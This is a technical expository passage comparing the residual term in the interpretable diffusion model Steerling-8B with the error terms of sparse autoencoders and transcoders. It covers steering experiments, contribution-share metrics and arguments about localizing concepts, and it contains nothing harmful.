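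### Three parts of every score in Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea with far more concepts. Its model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in blocks of masked tokens instead of always going from left to right.

Steerling-8B has 33,732 known concepts, which an automatic labelling system found in its training texts, and 101,196 unknown ones that it learns without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples of the unknown concepts, such as British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These help the model predict text, but few people would think to list them as concepts.

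For each token, the network produces a hidden vector h, which the concept module splits into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, with ε = h − k̂ − û.

The known part k̂ adds up the vectors of the known concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The discovered part û does the same for the unknown concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of a token y with weights W_y is exactly

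k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

Several losses give the parts their roles. A concept loss trains the known concepts on labels for short passages. A reconstruction loss trains û to match whatever the true known concepts leave out of h. A third loss, following the covariance penalty of Andersson and colleagues, keeps k̂ and û apart:

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(n − 1)).

Φ and Ψ hold the known and discovered vectors for n masked tokens, with their averages subtracted, and each vector has d dimensions. This loss trains only the discovered part. Madsen and colleagues argue for a linear measure because the output layer is linear, but the football example is a counterexample.

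The discovered concepts are even harder to separate from one another. To save memory, the model builds all 101,196 of their vectors from 256 shared directions, so most of these vectors must overlap. Pushing the model towards one discovered concept therefore also pushes it towards others.

The model's average score on seven benchmarks was 51.6, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 for six open models of similar size that used two to 16 times as much computing power. These models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't show how much the concepts lower the score. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, and concluded that the loss in performance from the module does not grow with scale. The module made up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

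### A sum that is exact for any concepts

Substituting the definition of ε into the first equation gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

When the model runs normally, the output layer therefore receives the same vector it would receive without a concept module. The three-part sum would be exact even if k̂ and û were random, because ε would make up the difference. Its exactness is therefore not evidence that the concepts drive the output. One commenter raised a similar worry in a forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, suggesting that the model could look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect.

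Editing a concept changes the score only if ε keeps its old value. If a user raises the activity of concept i from 0.2 to 0.8 with ε fixed, the score of token y changes by 0.6 times Kᵢ · W_y, where Kᵢ is the concept's vector. If the model recomputed ε from the same h, the new ε would cancel the edit.

Training has to make the model rely on the concepts. Besides using a reconstruction loss, which shrinks ε, Madsen and colleagues applied dropout to ε at a rate of 10%, and later 30%. In some training steps, they also replaced the predicted known concepts with the true ones. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing ε from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the model relies on its concepts than the exact sum is, but it doesn't separate the effect of the known concepts from that of the discovered ones.

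Madsen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with a billion parameters, without ε from the start. This reduced its ability so much that they kept ε in the final design. Even with more than 130,000 concepts, the model benefited from a part that belongs to none of them.

### Why a share of the score isn't control

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction comes from the concepts with

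(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|),

averaged over predictions on held-out text. The table shows this share after each stage of training, together with the independence loss, which is higher when k̂ and û overlap more.

| Stage | Known and discovered concepts | Remainder | Independence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 85.1% | 14.9% | 1.907 |
| Mid-training | 87.6% | 12.4% | 1.546 |
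| Instruction training | 89.3% | 10.7% | 2.863 |

The share combines known and discovered concepts. A model that got 80% of its score from discovered concepts and 5% from known ones would have the same share as a model with the opposite split, but a user could steer far less of the first model through named concepts. The reconstruction loss also trains the discovered part to absorb everything the known concepts leave out, so a small remainder is partly due to the training objective.

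A large share doesn't mean that the concepts decide which token wins, either. Suppose the model is choosing between two words:

| Word | Known concepts | Discovered concepts | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| "shop" | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The concepts account for 10 of the 12 points for "bank", or 83%. But they also contribute 10 points to "shop", so the remainder alone determines the answer.

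The formula also ignores signs. If the known concepts add 5 to a word's score, the discovered concepts subtract 5 and the remainder adds 2, the concepts' share is again 83%, although their contributions cancel out.

During instruction training, the share rose and the independence loss almost doubled. The loss may have risen partly because the concept vectors grew, which could also have raised the share. If that growth doesn't explain the whole increase in the loss, the discovered concepts now duplicate more of the information in the known ones, and editing a known concept leaves the duplicate unchanged.

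A more direct test, following the random-concept test of Zabounidis and colleagues, would replace a token's known concepts with those from another passage, hold û and ε fixed, and count how often the model outputs a different word.

### Steering Steerling-8B

In its announcement, Guide Labs argues that a high share matters for control because editing a concept then changes what the model does instead of "nudging a side channel". The pretrained model is a counterexample. Its share was 85%, but about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues pushed them.

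Their steering method adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in the later layers, before the concept module, rather than editing k̂ directly. The network then computes k̂, û and ε from a state that already includes the change, which is an advantage over changing a value in the bottleneck. Laguna and colleagues corrected classifiers in a similar way. However, researchers also steer ordinary language models by adding vectors to their hidden states, so success with this method doesn't show that the concept module controls the output. The main difference is that Steerling learns a vector for each concept in training, whereas for an ordinary model, someone has to estimate one afterwards.

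The steering test used 72 random concepts. For each, the model wrote 128 tokens, and another language model scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and the text's quality, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either is low.

| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
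| Pretrained | Concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the pretrained model express the concepts more strongly than naming them in the prompt did, but the text was much worse. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of injected concepts during training, so they added two losses in short phases of mid-training. One rewards the concept module for detecting the injected concept, and the other rewards the model for choosing words typical of it.

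A shorter experiment, on 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text, compared mid-training with and without the steering phases. The concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.208 without them and to 1.244 with them. The phases improved quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139, and barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. The lack of practice with injected concepts therefore seems to explain the poor quality better than it explains the weak concepts.

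After full mid-training, steering scored 1.148, still just below the 1.156 that a simple prompt scored with the pretrained model. A fair comparison would also need the prompt's score with the mid-trained model, which could well be higher.

The harmonic mean of two averages can also overstate how well a method works. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, even though every text had failed on one of the two scores. Madsen and colleagues therefore also calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results. By that measure the mid-trained model scored 0.963, up from 0.843 after pretraining.

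Neither score measures whether steering leaves the rest of the text alone. The researchers did find one side effect when suppressing a concept. Subtracting the vector for academic publishing lowered the scores of publishing words, as intended, but it also raised unrelated words whose weights pointed the other way, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now subtract only from words that the concept would have made more likely:

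new score = old score − s × max(0, a),

where a is the concept's effect on that word and s is the strength of the suppression. This stops the subtraction from promoting unrelated words. It can't remove a copy of the concept from û or ε, though, and it also penalises publishing words that the text needs for some other reason.

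## Residuals compared with the error terms of sparse dictionaries

Steerling's remainder ε is what is left of a hidden vector after subtracting the part its concepts account for. Researchers who study ordinary language models, which have no bottleneck, do the same subtraction. They break a trained network's activations into features, try to name the features, and keep what is left over as an error term. Like a bottleneck's residual, an error term carries unnamed information to the output. But the two arise differently, which affects what happens when someone changes a named unit.

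### Features plus an error

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a larger network's activations from a few active features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ and an activity fᵢ(x), which is zero for most features on any one input. The vector b is a constant, and the error term ε(x) is x minus the other terms on the right-hand side. The directions form a sparse dictionary, which in this work had 64 times as many features as x has dimensions.

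Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the features' activities, which keeps most of them at zero. The penalty also pushes part of each active feature into the error. Suppose the directions are at right angles and x contains an amount a of one feature. Training then favours the activity f that minimises

(a − f)² + λf,

which is f = a − λ/2 when a is large enough. The activity is too low by λ/2, and the error term contains the missing part.

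For example, let x = (4, 2, 1) and λ = 0.8. The dictionary has a "plural subject" feature for the first coordinate, a "relative clause" feature for the second and no feature for the third. The activities are 3.6 and 1.6, and the error is (0.4, 0.4, 1). Suppose the network outputs "are" if x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 3 is above zero and "is" otherwise.

| What the later layers receive | Values | Score | Answer |
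|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (4, 2, 1) | 1 | are |
| Features without the error | (3.6, 1.6, 0) | −1 | is |
| Features plus the error | (4, 2, 1) | 1 | are |
| "Plural" off, error kept | (0.4, 2, 1) | −2.6 | is |
| "Plural" off, error recomputed from x | (4, 2, 1) | 1 | are |

The error makes up 6% of the activation's squared length, but removing it changes the answer. Turning off "plural" while holding the error fixed also changes the answer, although 0.4 of the plural signal remains in the error. Recomputing the error after the edit cancels the edit, as it would in Steerling.

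Newer dictionaries use other penalties that shrink the features less, but some shrinkage remains. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, were about 10% smaller than the original activations.

### Replacement models

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but predicts the output of an MLP (a block of neurons in a language model) from the block's input. Researchers can replace all the MLPs with transcoders to build a replacement model, which computes with features instead of neurons.

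Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for an 18-layer language model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. Without error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

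To study a single prompt, researchers record the error at every layer and token position and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and the factors that rescale the activations. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only for that prompt, because every input has its own errors. An exact match is not evidence that the features are right, which is also true of Steerling's three-part sum.

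### What happens without the error terms

Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a small language model, in which the error terms made up 1% to 15% of the variance in activations. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of its performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

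Removing the error terms from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, severely disrupted the model. (This stream isn't a residual in the sense used for bottlenecks.) Removing the errors in the outputs of MLPs and attention layers did less harm, probably because each output is only one contribution to the total.

They also ran the opposite test, keeping all the error terms and removing a few important features, and the model could no longer do the task. The error terms were therefore necessary but not sufficient, whereas the ordinary residual that Zabounidis and colleagues tested on CUB was usually sufficient by itself.

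In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to predict profession. They examined the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier and removed 55 that they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% is chance. The edit removed only features, so the error terms can have held little usable information about gender. In the similar experiment on PCBM-h, by contrast, the researchers suspected that the residual still held information about the misleading concept.

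The errors in larger models are sizeable. Ameisen and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model, using 10 million features, and 21.7% for Haiku, using 30 million. They also trace how much of the influence on the output starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error terms. In one example, the tokens' share was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer.

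The errors can also hide the part of the computation that matters most. When a user asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling, to write malware, it refused. At the scrambled words, almost everything in the graph was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what caused the refusal.

A newer test on images found a smaller loss from removing the error terms. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) reports that a visual defect detector had an average AUC of 0.872 with the error terms and 0.837 without them. On corrupted images, the figures were 0.807 and 0.776. The dictionary alone preserved most of the detector's ability to rank images, so removing the error terms doesn't always make performance collapse.

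### Why larger dictionaries still leave an error

A larger dictionary can learn features that a smaller one misses, but this may not be enough to remove the error. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variation explained in most cases. Larger dictionaries also had trouble reconstructing mostly the same text as smaller ones.

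In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict barely changed as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features stayed fixed. Engels and colleagues think this nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn than the linear part does. When they trained new dictionaries on each part, the dictionaries left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part. The new features for the nonlinear part were also harder to interpret. These modest differences support the distinction between the two parts but don't show what the nonlinear part is.

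Some of the error comes from training dictionaries on very broad text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on clinical text left less error on such text than Gemma Scope did, and that a larger share of their error was nonlinear. The specialised dictionaries had apparently learned linear features that the general ones missed. Adding named concepts to a bottleneck for a particular task similarly leaves less for the residual to supply.

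### A small error doesn't prove that the features are right

Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of a single dictionary's error each affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Across different dictionaries, though, the size of the error is a poor indicator of how well the features explain the model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and added a trained linear map to correct their output. This model had a much larger reconstruction error than transcoders, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Adding further terms, including a direct linear path from the layer's input, improved the reconstruction but did not bring the probabilities closer. The comparison somewhat favours the sparsified MLPs, because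 the linear map was trained partly to match the original model's probabilities, while transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six dictionaries at the same place in Gemma 3 1B. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of how badly the features' effects predicted behaviour when combined.

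*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more extreme case, using artificial data with 3,200 known features. One type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while another type recovered 99.9% of all the features. Researchers can detect such a failure in a bottleneck by comparing its concepts with labels, but a real language model has no list of true features to compare against.

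### How the two remainders differ

The table compares an ordinary hybrid, PCBM-h and a sparse dictionary fitted to a finished network.

| | Residual trained with the concepts | Residual in PCBM-h | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets its value | Training on the task | Training on the task, after the concepts | Subtraction |
| Can it take work from named units? | Yes | No, their weights are already fixed | Not through the network's weights, but the sparsity penalty can push part of a feature into it |
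| What happens when a user changes a unit | Usually stays fixed | Stays fixed | Usually stays fixed where the edit is made |
| Effect of removal | Accuracy can collapse | Leaves the plain PCBM | Ranges from a small loss to severe disruption |
| When people name the units | Before training | Before training | After training |

An ordinary hybrid's loss has no term that keeps the residual small, so the task predictor can shift weight from the named concepts to the residual. By contrast, a sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise its error, so its features capture as much of the activation as the sparsity penalty allows. The network it is trained on is also frozen, so the later layers can't learn to rely more on the error.

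Steerling falls between these cases. It computes ε by subtraction, but the rest of the network trains alongside the concepts and could learn to depend on ε.

Holding the remainder fixed causes similar problems in both fields. In a local replacement model, changing an early feature leaves the errors at later layers at their old values, whereas the original network would recompute everything there. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in the replacement model and the original network and compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the match became much worse over further layers. The fixed errors may not be the only cause, since the transcoders may also respond differently from the original MLPs.

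Researchers who use a sparse dictionary can test an edit by making it in the original network and seeing whether the predicted effect occurs. A hybrid bottleneck has no original network for comparison, so its designers need labelled data to find out whether a correction works.

The size of an error term is also visible on each input. In the malware example, the researchers could tell from the large errors that their features explained little of the computation. A hybrid's residual has no such target, and it may be large just because it supplies useful information. It can therefore be hard for a user to notice leakage poisoning, in which noisy images produce misleading residuals.

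### PCBM-h and its residual

PCBM-h is the closest match among the bottleneck designs, because it also starts from a frozen network and adds a remainder to a fixed set of named units. In some cases, its residual is nearly an error term in the final scores. Suppose the original model is a linear classifier that computes u₀ · e from an embedding e. The concept part f(ĉ) and the residual r(e) are also linear in e, so their sum can match it. When it does,

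r(e) = u₀ · e − f(ĉ).

The residual then equals the original scores minus the concept part. In practice, PCBM-h was slightly less accurate than the original model, so its scores did not match the original's exactly.

PCBM-h's residual differs from an error term in two ways. It is trained to predict the correct labels, whereas an error term preserves the original network's behaviour, including its mistakes. The residual is also a single function that works on any new image. A local replacement model needs the original network to run on each new prompt first, because its error terms come from the original's activations.

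Removing the residual also has a different effect from removing a sparse dictionary's error term. The concept part of PCBM-h learned to classify images on its own, so it still works without the residual, though less accurately. Removing the error term leaves a language model's later layers with only the dictionary's reconstructions, which they were never trained to use alone.

The residual in PCBM-h also enters at the last step, so a change to a concept shifts the scores by the same amount whatever the residual is. An error term can pass through many more layers and change the effect of an edit. For example, suppose a later neuron computes max(0, x₁ + 2x₃ − 3) from the activation in the earlier table. Turning off "plural" lowers the neuron's output from 3 to 0 with the error in place, but only from 0.6 to 0 without it.

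### Is localization the same problem in both fields?

In a position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that research on sparse dictionaries and concept bottlenecks shares the goal of localizing concepts. On this view, localization is a formal version of monosemanticity, where a feature responds to only one concept. Dictionary researchers treat extra information as unavoidable and try to control where it goes, and Espinosa Zarlenga urges bottleneck researchers to do the same.

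Researchers in both fields want to change one known unit and get a predictable change in the output. But monosemanticity and localization are different properties. A feature is monosemantic if it represents only one concept, while a concept is localized if its information isn't also available elsewhere. Several monosemantic features can still carry information about the same concept.

Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" may have a clear and narrow meaning, but when one is turned off, others can still promote the word. The researchers often group related features by hand and change them together, much as Koh and colleagues correct related concepts as a group.

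This may also help explain why they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity, instead of zero, to change an output. They suspect that their edits capture only part of the mechanisms. Some of the signal could remain in other features or in the error term, like the 0.4 left over in the "plural" example.

The other condition for benign leakage, sufficiency, is much easier to meet with a dictionary. Once the features' activities are known, the activation and the error differ only by a known sum, so each determines the other. The error therefore contains any information the activation has beyond the features. A hybrid has to learn a sufficient residual, which L_int encourages.

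A more basic difference is that a named concept has a true value, while a feature found with a sparse dictionary usually doesn't. A user can correct "black wings" by looking at the bird, and researchers can measure whether accuracy rises. A dictionary feature gets its name only after someone has studied when it is active, and the name may be too broad or wrong. A user can turn the feature up or down, but normally has no correct value to set it to. Localization as Espinosa Zarlenga defines it compares a unit with the true concept, so applying it to a dictionary requires concept labels from another source.

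Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, suggest using bottlenecks to supply this reference. They describe bottlenecks and sparse dictionaries as ways of choosing directions in a network's activations, with labels for bottlenecks and without them for dictionaries. They test whether a few dictionary features together reproduce a bottleneck's direction for a known concept. A match can show that the dictionary contains the concept, but not that the concept is absent from the error term or that the network uses those features.

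Despite the geometric likeness, the two methods also use their directions for different purposes. An autoencoder rebuilds the activation from its directions, so whatever they miss becomes the error, while a bottleneck uses its directions only to compute concept scores. Subtracting the named directions from an activation would leave a remainder, but the bottleneck's task predictor wouldn't necessarily receive any of it.

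L_int doesn't transfer directly to dictionaries either, because it needs true concept values and a task predictor that can learn to use them. A dictionary fitted to a language model that is already trained normally has neither. A residual could still replace the features if dictionaries gained a trained side channel, such as the "low-rank dense" one that Engels and colleagues suggest for information that sparse features fail to capture. In an autoencoder, a linear channel of full rank could copy the whole activation, leaving nothing for the features to represent. Training would favour this because the sparsity penalty applies only to the features. A channel of lower rank could copy less, but it could still carry the directions that matter most for the output, including ones that features would otherwise represent.
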